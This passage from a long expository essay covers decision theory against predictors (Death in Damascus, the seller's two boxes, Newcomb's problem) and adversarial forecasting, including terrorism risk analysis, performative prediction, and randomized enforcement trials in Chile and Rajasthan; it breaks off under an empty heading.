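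Lu's *On Dicing with Death* reproduces the calculation. The coin gives an even chance of survival, so it is worth 5 minus the fee. For a causal reasoner, going is worth 10*d* and staying is worth 10(1 − *d*), where *d* is the probability that Death is in the city he would leave. These values always average 5, so at least one is 5 or more, and the coin can never be the best option, however small the fee. But a man who chooses a city himself will almost certainly die, while the coin saves him half the time. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false. An evidential reasoner would pay for the coin even if the fee were worth almost half as much as his life.

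Wolfgang Schwarz (2017), who defends causal decision theory, replied in a blog post also titled *Dicing with death*. He argues that a causal reasoner who deliberates to the end is left undecided, and that something other than reasoning then has to break the tie. The average payoff depends on whether Death can also foresee how the tie will be broken.

| What Death can foresee | Undecided causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
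|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the tie breaks | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| How the tie breaks, but not the coin | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument works only if Death can foresee how the man will break a tie but not how the coin will land. Schwarz thinks that causal decision theory then permits no choice. If the man is undecided, he is sure to die, so he would rather do anything else. But if he is certain that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same even chance of survival without the fee. To make this vivid, Schwarz supposes that the fee is the loss of both arms. But a man who skips the coin at the last moment keeps his even chance only if Death did not foresee the switch, and this Death would have foreseen it. Schwarz grants that deciding to toss the coin is the best of the unstable options.

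Lu defends causal decision theory by asking how Death could predict a person so well and yet be unable to predict a coin. The story is incomplete without an explanation, and Lu argues that supplying one casts doubt on the intuition in favor of paying for the coin. It is fair to ask for an explanation when the person is a human traveler. But it is easy to give one when a planner relies on software, because an opponent may have a copy of the software and no access to a physical randomizer. That planner should be willing to pay for the randomizer, which in the patrol example is worth up to 0.2 a day, the difference between the best fixed plan and a mix whose draw stays secret.

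### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a predictor with a motive, a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before the sale, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she can predict any randomizer he has.

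Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents. An evidential reasoner sees this and buys nothing.

A causal reasoner ignores what his choice would reveal about the prediction. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the probabilities he assigns to the seller having predicted that he would buy the first box, the second box or neither. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. He values that box at $1.50 or more and expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

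The seller does not need to be a good predictor. If she is right 55% of the time, she can lower the prize in a box from $3 to $2.10. The causal reasoner still expects to gain at least 5 cents, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that any accuracy above one half is enough if she chooses the prize carefully. They compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where an online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more than it lost.

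In a second version, the buyer is certain to lose money. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causal reasoner knows that he will otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Experience may not help the buyer. Suppose that a seller who always predicts correctly makes the offer on 100 days, and the buyer buys one box each day. He loses $100. The other box contained $3 every time, so at least one of the two boxes was full on 50 days or more. His records suggest that buying that box every day would have earned at least $50, but the seller would have predicted this and left the box empty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) uses a simplified version of the offer to prove that no learner can guarantee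 Hannan-consistency, meaning a long-run average as good as that of the best fixed action in hindsight, when the environment may be predicting the learner. A planner who tests a new strategy on an opponent's old moves can make the buyer's mistake, because those moves were responses to the old strategy.

### How causal decision theorists reply

The seller can probably predict the buyer better than chance, given how people play rock-paper-scissors. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict the buyer's choice exactly by running the code. Some causal decision theorists might object that nobody could predict the buyer well enough, but this assumes that the seller does no better than chance.

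A more promising reply is that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller cannot predict the toss, he finds $3 half the time and gains 50 cents on average. But causal decision theory does not require him to toss it. A causal reasoner is willing to randomize only when the boxes seem equally good to him, and a seller may be able to make them unequal by adding a cent to one. She can also punish randomizing by watching him decide and emptying both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so he chooses a box without it and loses 25 cents on average, as before.

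In *More troublesome sequential choices* (2021), Schwarz says that the buyer should remain undecided between the boxes. When he is about to buy one, he has evidence that the other is the better purchase, so no choice is stable. If the seller cannot foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday. If she can foresee it, indecision isn't stable either. Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is then better than buying a box, but he could also accept that rationality does not determine what the buyer should do in this case.

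Schwarz also objects to Oesterheld and Conitzer's use of the word "orthodox" for a theory in which the buyer relies on the beliefs he had before deliberating. In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), he writes that he knows of nobody who has defended it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied in the comments that he has heard people defend it in conversation. Gallow himself uses "orthodox" for the view that an act is permissible at a given time if it looks best at that time, and he names Armendt as a defender. Neither view protects a predictable buyer. A buyer who follows Armendt's shortcut and just picks a box loses money if the seller can predict how he picks.

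The same post shows that indecision can even make a person easier to predict. Suppose Death correctly predicts 60% of firm decisions but always predicts where an undecided man will end up. A man who firmly decides on either city then has a 40% chance of surviving, while one who stays undecided has no chance.

Another possible reply is that the buyer should decide in advance to decline. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory in which he follows on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. Buying nothing is certainly better than paying 20 cents, so he avoids the sure loss. But a plan he adopts on Monday cannot affect the prediction the seller made on Sunday, so causal reasoning about whole plans still favors buying a box. For him to decline, he would have to commit before the prediction, and the seller would have to be able to detect or foresee the commitment. Oddly,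 under the modified theory, having made a trivial earlier decision, such as whether to eat a peppermint, can also change what the buyer should do now, because it changes the moment from which he evaluates his plans.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that the buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. He would then buy nothing. This approach is close to choosing the fixed action with the best worst case, and it requires very little knowledge of the predictor. However, he would also turn down the offer when the seller is only guessing, and so give up 50 cents.

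### When the predictor runs a copy

Another reply comes from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor offers a person a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. A causal reasoner takes both because his choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, but he usually gets only $1,000 because the predictor has usually foreseen his choice.

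However, if the predictor simulates the person, the person cannot be sure that he is not the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how this changes the causal calculation. Suppose he gives each possibility a probability of one half. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If he is the real person, taking one box costs him $1,000. Taking one box is then better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

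Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, accepts this argument and thinks that near-perfect prediction of a person would require such a simulation, which may never be possible. But he points out that a predictor could copy the state of an AI running on an ordinary digital computer, run the copy on a faster machine with the same artificial surroundings, and know the AI's choice before the original makes it. He does not assume that the right decision for such an AI is the same as for a human.

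In the seller's boxes case, a copy of the buyer's program may or may not reproduce his random draw. If the copy draws its own random numbers, tossing a coin still earns the buyer 50 cents on average. If it uses the same seed, every box he buys is empty, and the best policy is to buy nothing. The simulation argument does not lead him to that policy. If he expects the copy to decline, he expects both boxes to be full, and he would gain $2 by buying one if he is the real buyer. Cooper and colleagues prove that causal reasoning of this kind is compatible with the best policy under certain conditions. However, they assume that each run draws independently, and they show that the result does not hold in general without this assumption.

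Functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares propose in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, handles the shared seed better. Roughly, a person chooses as if he were setting the output of his reasoning everywhere it runs, including inside the predictor. Under this theory the buyer declines, because the seller would predict any decision to buy a box and leave that box empty. A planner whose opponent runs the same model on the same inputs can likewise ask which recommendation would be best if the opponent had already read it. The defender with one guard would then guard the first target.

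## Forecasting an opponent who reacts to the forecast

Planners usually judge a forecasting model by its record, but a model that is well calibrated on past data can fail as soon as the planner acts on it. A model is well calibrated if events it gives a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

In the patrol example, suppose the defender has always guarded the first target, which is worth 4 to the attacker, and he has always struck the second, which is worth 1. A model fitted to this record predicts that he will strike the second target, and it has never been wrong. But if she moves the guard there, an attacker who sees the change will strike the first target, and her loss will rise from 1 to 4. The model fails because the record only shows what he did while the first target was guarded. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after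 Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust to the change.

A forecast can also fail because the opponent reacts to it or knows something the forecaster does not. Keeping the forecast secret can prevent the reaction, but not failures caused by what the opponent knows.

### Rankings that defeat or fulfill themselves

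*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates all of these failures. It criticizes probabilistic risk assessment, a method that engineers developed for hazards such as reactor accidents and that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also applied to terrorism. The method's basic formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the damage a successful attack would do.

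Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. So he chooses the third, and the attacks ranked most likely will not happen, whatever order the experts settle on.

Another attacker has no idea which attack would work, so he attempts whichever one the defender's experts rank as most likely to succeed. Their top-ranked attack always happens, but Brown and Cox point out that a randomly generated ranking would be just as accurate. The same experts could have a terrible record against one attacker and a perfect record against the other, and neither record would measure their skill.

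### What the attacker can find out

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender keeps her analysis secret. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, and both sides know these figures. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has not prepared. She can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success. Her preparations reduce the deaths but not his chance of success, so they do not affect his choice.

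A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends preparing heavily for it. If the attacker has to choose on the basis of the shared figures, this is correct. But suppose he can first research plan B and find out for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he then carries it out. Otherwise he tries plan A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Compared with no preparation, the expected number of lives saved is:

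- heavy preparation for B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- light preparation for both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The 60% estimate was right, but the defender mistakenly treated plan B's better odds as a prediction of what the attacker would do after learning more. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and picks A if both would work. The expected deaths in the table follow from their figures.

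| What the attacker can learn first | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, heavy preparation for B | Expected deaths, light preparation for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The attacker's research matters only if it can change his choice. Suppose the only possible results would put B's chance of success at 40% or 80%, and A's at 25% or 35%. He would choose B whatever he found, so the defender should still prepare heavily for B.

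A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn doesn't know which row applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means listing all the attack probabilities that fit what she knows and choosing the plan with the fewest expected deaths in the worst case. Here the rule selects light preparation for both, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. But it ignores how likely each row is. If only the first two rows are possible, light preparation is better only when the chance that he can research plan B is above 62.5%. If she has good evidence that he can't, following the robust rule would double the expected deaths.

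Brown and Cox also make the misleading claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he then makes no attempt 28% of the time. He gives up only attacks that would have failed, and the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he can learn nothing useful.

### A record that reflects past choices

In another of their examples, the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks of two types. She can't tell elite attackers from ordinary ones, so she sees only the first row of this table.

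| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type A looks four times as likely to succeed, so she strengthens her defenses against it. But both groups succeed about twice as often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If her new defenses push everyone to type B and each group's success rate stays the same, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%.

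The numbers are invented, and the elite group's 91% is based on only eleven attacks. Brown and Cox also don't explain why the best attackers would favor the type that fails more often, though that type might do more damage. Still, the defender needs to know why the attackers chose as they did, and a longer record of the same kind would only make the misleading average more precise.

### The dispute over terrorism risk assessment

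Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article in which Ezell and colleagues defended the use of attack probabilities. Ezell and colleagues argued that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineering failures in this respect. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk.

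There is a good case for using probabilities, because a defender who divides a budget between threats is already judging that some matter more than others, even if she doesn't write down the odds. Brown and Cox's figure of 576,000 uses attack probabilities of 60% and 40%. They derived these by working out what the attacker would do with his research, so the disagreement is about where the probabilities should come from.

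The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized DHS's 2006 assessment for treating terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. The assessment used an event tree, which divides an attack into a sequence of steps and gives each possible outcome a probability. The report advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected this and other flaws.

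The committee recommended that DHS supplement its event trees with models of an intelligent attacker. One option keeps the tree but has the terrorist choose the most damaging branch wherever the decision is his. Another, which Brown helped develop, is an optimization in three stages. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack he can carry out, and the defender then limits the damage with what she has bought. If the attacker wants something other than maximum damage, the defender does better than the model predicts, but she may spend heavily on defending against an attack that nobody intends to make. The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. This is a fairly cheap way to find weaknesses, but it does not show which defenses are worth the money.

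Ezell replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems. In a rejoinder, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right on both points, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads. Ezell's doubt about real problems was also fair, since the National Academies noted in their own comparison that nobody yet knew how long the game-theoretic method would take to run on problems of realistic size.

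The two sides also disagreed about forecasting records. Ezell cited the standards for a US military crisis-prediction system, which were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation by O'Brien (2010), who found that naive models could come close to these targets by relying on whether a conflict was already under way. A model that used only this information would miss every start and every end of a conflict. This shows that the targets were too easy, though a model that met them could still be useful. A planner most needs a warning when the opponent is about to do something different, and a model with a good average score may still fail to give one.

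### Simulating the opponent's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, a method that David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced, derives the forecast from the opponent's own decision problem. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, describe how a defender would use it:

1. She writes down the attacker's decision as he would see it, including his options, how much he values each outcome, how likely he thinks an attack is to succeed, and what he expects her to do.
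2. She replaces each number she is unsure of with a probability distribution.
3. She draws a value from each distribution and works out the best option for an attacker with those values.
4. She repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which an option comes out best is her forecast of the probability that he will choose it.

The hardest input to estimate is what the attacker expects her to do, since he may be analyzing her decision just as she analyzes his. She can simulate his analysis of her, then her analysis of him within that, and so on. She stops at the level where she has no more information, uses a distribution that favors no particular answer, and checks whether changing it would alter the recommendation. Equilibrium analysis avoids this regress by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, which Rios and Rios Insua consider unrealistic for terrorism.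 But if she stops the regress at some level, the attacker may reason further than she did.

In their example, the defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights, and the attackers choose whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing her decision. She thinks an attempt would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. If no hijacking succeeds, she values the outcome at 80 with marshals and 100 without, because marshals are costly. If one succeeds, the values are 0 and 10.

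She believes there is an 80% chance that the attackers can analyze her decision. Over 10,000 runs, attackers who can do so attack 84% of the time, and those who can't attack 39% of the time. Her forecast probability of an attack, *a*, is therefore 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. Her expected value is 80 − 8*a* = 74 with marshals and 100 − 72*a*, or about 46, without them, so she uses the marshals.

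The forecast depends on many assumed distributions, but the decision is much less sensitive to them. Marshals are the better choice whenever *a* is above about 0.31, so the forecast could be more than 40 points too high without changing the recommendation. Calculating such a threshold is a useful check on any forecast of an opponent, including an AI adviser's.

When the attacker can see the defense before he acts, the defender makes a separate forecast for each defense she might choose. This directly addresses the Lucas critique. In the patrol example, she would forecast a strike on the second target if the guard stays and on the first if he moves, so she would leave him in place. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applies the method to choosing a route.

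Weak experimental evidence suggests that analyzing the opponent's decision improves forecasts. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from April 2019 with 96 people in Spain. The participants forecast whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days, whether Coca-Cola's chief executive would announce a marijuana-based drink, and whether the tennis player Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. They first gave a direct probability, then estimated how likely success would have to be for the person to act and how likely they thought success actually was. The researchers combined these two estimates into a new forecast.

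They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. One rule for combining the answers assumed that the person would certainly act if success was likely enough and otherwise certainly would not. This rule did worse than the direct forecasts. Three less extreme rules, including one from adversarial risk analysis, did better. Even so, about half of the combined forecasts scored worse than 0.25.

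Some of the improvement may come from caution. One of the three successful rules can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, whatever the participant answers, so it avoids the worst scores. The experiment also covered only three events, and none of the people involved in them was preparing for what the participants would do. It therefore tests whether breaking a forecast into parts helps, but not whether the method works against an opponent who reacts.

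### Forecasts that change their own data

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) begins its history of self-defeating forecasts with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that some forecasts remain correct after people react to them.

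Suppose the police send more patrols to a district when the forecast probability of a burglary there is higher, so that a forecast of *f* changes the actual probability to 0.6 − 0.5*f*. If they forecast 60%, the actual probability falls to 30%. A forecast of 40% is accurate, because it reduces the actual probability to 40%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea to machine learning. Let *θ* stand for the settings of a model and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results when the planner uses it. Let *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) be the model's loss on a data point *z*, for example its squared error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

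PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is *stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one brings about. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it brings about itself. In the burglary example with squared error, the stable forecast is 40%, with an expected error of 0.240. The optimal forecast is 42.5%, with an expected error of about 0.239, although the actual probability is then 38.75%. Forecasting slightly too high reduces the error because it leads to extra patrols, which make burglaries rarer and therefore easier to predict. If the planner wants fewer burglaries rather than accurate forecasts, the loss should count burglaries and the cost of patrols.

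The two kinds of model correspond to the two ways of playing a game described in the discussion of commitment. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, relate optimal models to the leader's best commitment and stable models to equilibrium when both sides choose at once. Optimal models are harder to identify. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a planner can check that a model is stable using only the data that results from using it, but has to know what would happen under every alternative model to check that it is optimal.

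Strategic classification is a special case in which people change the model's inputs to get a better decision. For example, a loan applicant might change how many credit lines he has open without becoming more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues assume that each applicant makes the change whose benefit most exceeds its cost. This assumption determines *D*(*θ*). The optimal model is then the best one for the bank to commit to before applicants respond.

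### When retraining settles down

Many organizations deal with changing data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to data gathered while the last one was in use. This works in the burglary example, where the forecasts start at 60% and go to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, with the distance from 40% halving each time.

Retraining fails if the opponent reacts more strongly to the forecast. Suppose the actual probability is 1.1 − 1.5*f*, limited to between 0 and 1, where *f* is the forecast. A forecast of 44% would be stable, but retraining from 50% gives forecasts of 35%, 57.5%, 24% and 74%, and then alternates between 0% and 100% forever.

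Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount, *γ* is a minimum for how strongly the loss curves upward, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. For squared error in the burglary example, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is *ε* < 1, which holds in the first version (*ε* = 0.5) but not in the second (*ε* = 1.5). If the reaction is too strong or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to converge.

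More computing power may not solve this. Anagnostides and colleagues show that when the reaction is even slightly stronger than the threshold, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in general games that are not zero-sum, a problem with no known efficient method.

### Retraining in matching pennies

An opponent reacts most strongly to a forecast when he wants it to be wrong. In matching pennies, the planner and the opponent each choose heads or tails. The planner wins if the choices match, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the planner fits a model to the opponent's latest move and plays what the model predicts, the opponent can run the same model and play the opposite.

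| Round | The model predicts, and the planner plays | The opponent plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Tails | Opponent |
| 2 | Tails | Heads | Opponent |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | Opponent |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Opponent |

Each new model fits the latest data perfectly and is wrong about the next move. Retraining more often only speeds up the cycle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, where the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. No single forecast is stable, because a tiny change around one half reverses the outcome.

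Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In matching pennies, a forecast based on the opponent's whole record settles near 50%, because he plays heads and tails about equally often. But if the planner always plays whichever side looks slightly more likely, the opponent can still work out the choice and win every round.

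The 50% forecast matches the opponent's long-run frequencies but does not help the planner win. Perdomo proves this more generally. A forecaster who may randomize can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however the outcomes react, so Morgenstern was too pessimistic about this kind of accuracy. But these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, and in the worst case no alternative has a higher squared error.

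Randomizing between models can also restore stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) uses Hannan-consistent learning algorithms, which do as well on average in the long run as the best single model in hindsight. If the planner draws at random from the models such an algorithm produces, the mixture is approximately stable however the data react to the models.

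Such algorithms exist for squared error, but not for wins and losses in matching pennies when the opponent foresees every draw. The reason is the same as with the seller's two boxes. If the opponent knows only the odds, the planner can win half the rounds without a forecast by playing each side half the time.

Most of this theory assumes that the data depend only on the planner's current model, not on earlier ones. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on every model the planner has used so far. Real opponents need time to notice a pattern and respond, so a forecast that their response would eventually make wrong may still be useful for a while, and for longer if they learn slowly.

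## How quickly people learn a predictable pattern: two field experiments

Two teams of economists have measured how quickly people learn a plan aimed at them. In randomized trials against fish vendors in Chile and drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, the authorities followed a predictable pattern in some places and an unpredictable one in others. The unpredictable pattern worked better in both. The results differ on whether acting more often helps the planner or mainly helps opponents learn faster.

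### Illegal fish in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish breeds. Most consumers buy hake at street markets, and the vendors move between markets in a group called a circuit. A circuit might set up in one neighborhood on Wednesdays and Sundays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) report a trial they ran with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. The service agreed to inspect 83 of the 106 circuits in the study. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

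Inspectors were scheduled to visit 39 of these circuits on the same days every week. In the other 44, the researchers varied the days at random but kept the number of weekly visits the same. They assigned 49 of the 83 circuits to one visit a week and 34 to two. To measure sales, they sent mystery shoppers, surveyors who posed as customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers did not know which circuits the service was inspecting, and the inspectors did not know about the study.

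| Inspection schedule | Reduction in stalls offering hake (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| Predictable | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Once a week | 16.2 | 9.0 |
| Twice a week | 7.0 | 9.5 |

These reductions came on top of a 36-point fall in the control markets over the same period. The effect of predictable visits is not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of schedule is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), but its size is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of unpredictable visits runs from about 1 to 38 points. The difference between one and two visits a week could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). The trial is therefore fairly good evidence for unpredictability, but only weak evidence that extra visits can backfire.

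Unpredictable visits cost the service about 10% more because it had to keep inspectors on call, but they cost an estimated $4.51 for each hake saved, compared with $13.11 for predictable visits.

### What each visit teaches

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak use a model to explain how extra visits could backfire. In the model, a vendor learns from each visit that inspections are more likely than she thought, which discourages her from selling. She also learns what the inspectors overlook, which helps her avoid a fine the next time.

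Let *v* be her gain from selling hake on a given day, *F* the fine and *θ* the chance of an inspection as she sees it. She can take precautions at a cost *c*, and if an inspector comes, they save her from the fine with probability *g*. Her expected payoffs are:

- selling openly: *v* − *Fθ*
- selling with precautions: *v* − *Fθ*(1 − *g*) − *c*
- not selling: 0

With *v* = 1, *F* = 18 and *c* = 0.1, which are in line with their simulations, a vendor who knows no loopholes sells only if *θ* is below 1/18 (about 5.6%). A vendor who has learned to escape 70% of fines sells as long as *θ* is below 0.9/5.4 (about 16.7%). So if a series of visits raises *θ* from 5% to 15% but also teaches her the loopholes, she keeps selling, although the same rise would have stopped her if she hadn't learned them.

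In their simulation, frequent visits reduce sales faster than infrequent ones at first, but do worse between periods 12 and 24 of 30. After that they do better again, because vendors have little left to learn and the higher chance of inspection matters most. The model therefore supports infrequent visits only for a limited time, and the trial lasted one month.

In the model, a vendor also estimates the chance of inspection separately for each market, so if inspectors always visit the same one, she soon moves her hake sales to the other. Dividing visits equally between the markets prevents this if there are enough visits to deter her at both. If there are too few, the inspectors do better in the long run by concentrating on one market, where they can at least stop the sales.

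### Hidden and "frozen" hake

The vendors evaded the ban in two main ways. Some kept hake out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that it had been frozen since August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was also illegal, but the inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that their "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

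Once inspections had begun, the shoppers found no vendors selling "frozen" or hidden hake in control markets more than 10 kilometers from an inspected circuit. In the inspected circuits, 7.2% of vendors sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold it hidden. Few stalls there still offered hake by the end of the month, but nearly 70% of those that did used one of these loopholes. Almost all vendors who still sold hake after four visits used one.

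These tricks made enforcement look more effective than it was. Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly displaying fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points. When the researchers included hidden and "frozen" hake, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. The inspectors' own records were even more misleading, because inspectors found illegal hake at only 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the shoppers' rate. A planner that measures success only through its own inspections may mistake better hiding for compliance.

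Vendors seem to have learned the schedule too. In some circuits, inspectors visited several markets on different weekdays, and in others they always visited the same market on the same weekday. With the number of visits held equal, vendors in the circuits with varied inspections cut their sales by 9 points more in the second half of the month. Individual vendors also sold more hake at markets where they had not met an inspector. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within a circuit, rather than selecting them at random. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also did not specify their tests of the learning model in advance.

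The vendors had few visits to learn from. Inspectors never reached about three in ten of the circuits assigned to them. Over the month, circuits assigned one visit a week received an average of 1.4 visits, and those assigned two a week received 4.1. Unpredictable circuits received about as many visits as predictable ones (2.7 and 2.4 on average), so the number of visits probably does not explain why unpredictability helped.

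In some areas, the service also used letters, flyers and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban, an approach that gave vendors no inspection pattern to learn. Where it did so without inspections, the share of stalls offering hake fell by 13.1 percentage points, about as much as with inspections. Vendors did not hide or "freeze" their fish, since hiding hake doesn't help sell it to customers who don't want it. The government expanded the campaign the following year but did not adopt the unpredictable inspections, because vendors might keep finding new ways around them.

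### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial at 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. The researchers assigned 75 stations to hold checkpoints only at the top-ranked place, on the same weekday where possible, and 72 to rotate among all three places on random days. Stations in these two groups held one, two or three checkpoints a week for one to three months. The other 76 stations were controls. Drivers had almost no experience of such checks. Surveyors saw only seven checkpoints on 925 nights of observation at control stations.

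Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents across the station's whole area, both during the crackdown and in the 90 days after it. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect. The difference between the two strategies was significant for accidents (*p* = 0.013) but not for deaths.

According to the abstract of an earlier version, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. The 2024 abstract repeats this, but the main text gives those figures as the average effect of all checkpoints, fixed and rotating. For rotation alone, it reports reductions of 35% and 36% at stations that used their own officers. At some other stations, special teams from the district reserve ran the checkpoints. Including those stations lowers the effect of rotation to about 30% for accidents and 32% for deaths, going by the paper's coefficients.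 A typical station recorded about one night accident a month, so rotation prevented roughly one every three months.

The researchers first registered the trial in August 2017, according to its registry entry, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2017). That was almost six years after the last checkpoints, so the registration could not limit their choice of analysis as registration before the trial would have.

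The number of drunk drivers caught also suggests that people learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The average was about 1.3 per checkpoint. At fixed sites the number fell by 0.1 with each week of the crackdown, while at rotating sites it hardly changed. The decline is more likely to mean that drunk drivers were taking other roads than that fewer people were driving drunk, because accidents had not clearly fallen around the fixed sites.

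### How drivers learned

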